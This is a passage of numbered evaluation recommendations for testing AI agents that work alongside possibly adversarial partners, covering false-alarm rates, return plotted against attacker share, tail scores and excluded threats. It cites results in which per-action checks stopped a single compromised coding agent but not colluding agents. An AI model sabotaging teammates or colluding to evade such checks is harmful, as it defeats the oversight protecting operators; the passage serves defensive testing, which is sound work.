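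5. Measure false alarms with honest partners. Decide in advance what counts as one, such as taking over a partner's task or refusing its help, and report how much return each false alarm costs. Low-skill partners matter most here because they are the easiest to mistake for saboteurs. The sample also needs to be large. If an agent raises no false alarms with 100 honest partners, its true rate could still be 3%. At p = 1%, false alarms would then outnumber adversaries by about three to one. Hagag and colleagues take a similar approach, reporting how often attacks succeed alongside how many harmless tasks the team still completes.

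6. Plot the mean return against p. For a fixed mix of honest partners, the plot is a straight line from the honest mean at p = 0 to the adversarial mean at p = 100%. Operators can read off the value for their own workplace and see where one agent overtakes another. It is worth drawing a second line for the most harmful attacker found, because real attackers may copy whatever works best. Both lines need margins of error.

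7. Report a tail score and the worst case found. Give CVaR for more than one tail size, with the value of p behind each figure. The lowest return is only the worst case found, and it needs a fresh measurement. If 12 attackers are equally harmful and each measured return has a standard error of 5 points, the lowest of the 12 will be about 8 points too low on average, purely by chance. The tester should therefore pick the most harmful attacker from one set of episodes and measure its effect in another.

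8. List what the test left out. *How Far Does the Poison Travel?* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on teams of AI agents, provides a good model. Its attacker controls one legitimate participant with ordinary privileges, and the paper explicitly excludes stolen credentials, collusion, supply-chain attacks and several other threats. Hagag and colleagues' experiments with teams of coding agents show why such exclusions matter. Defences that checked each action cut the success rate of a single compromised agent by 60 percentage points, but gave no measurable protection when agents colluded. Those attacks followed fixed templates, so an entry for attackers that adapt to the defence would belong on the list as well.
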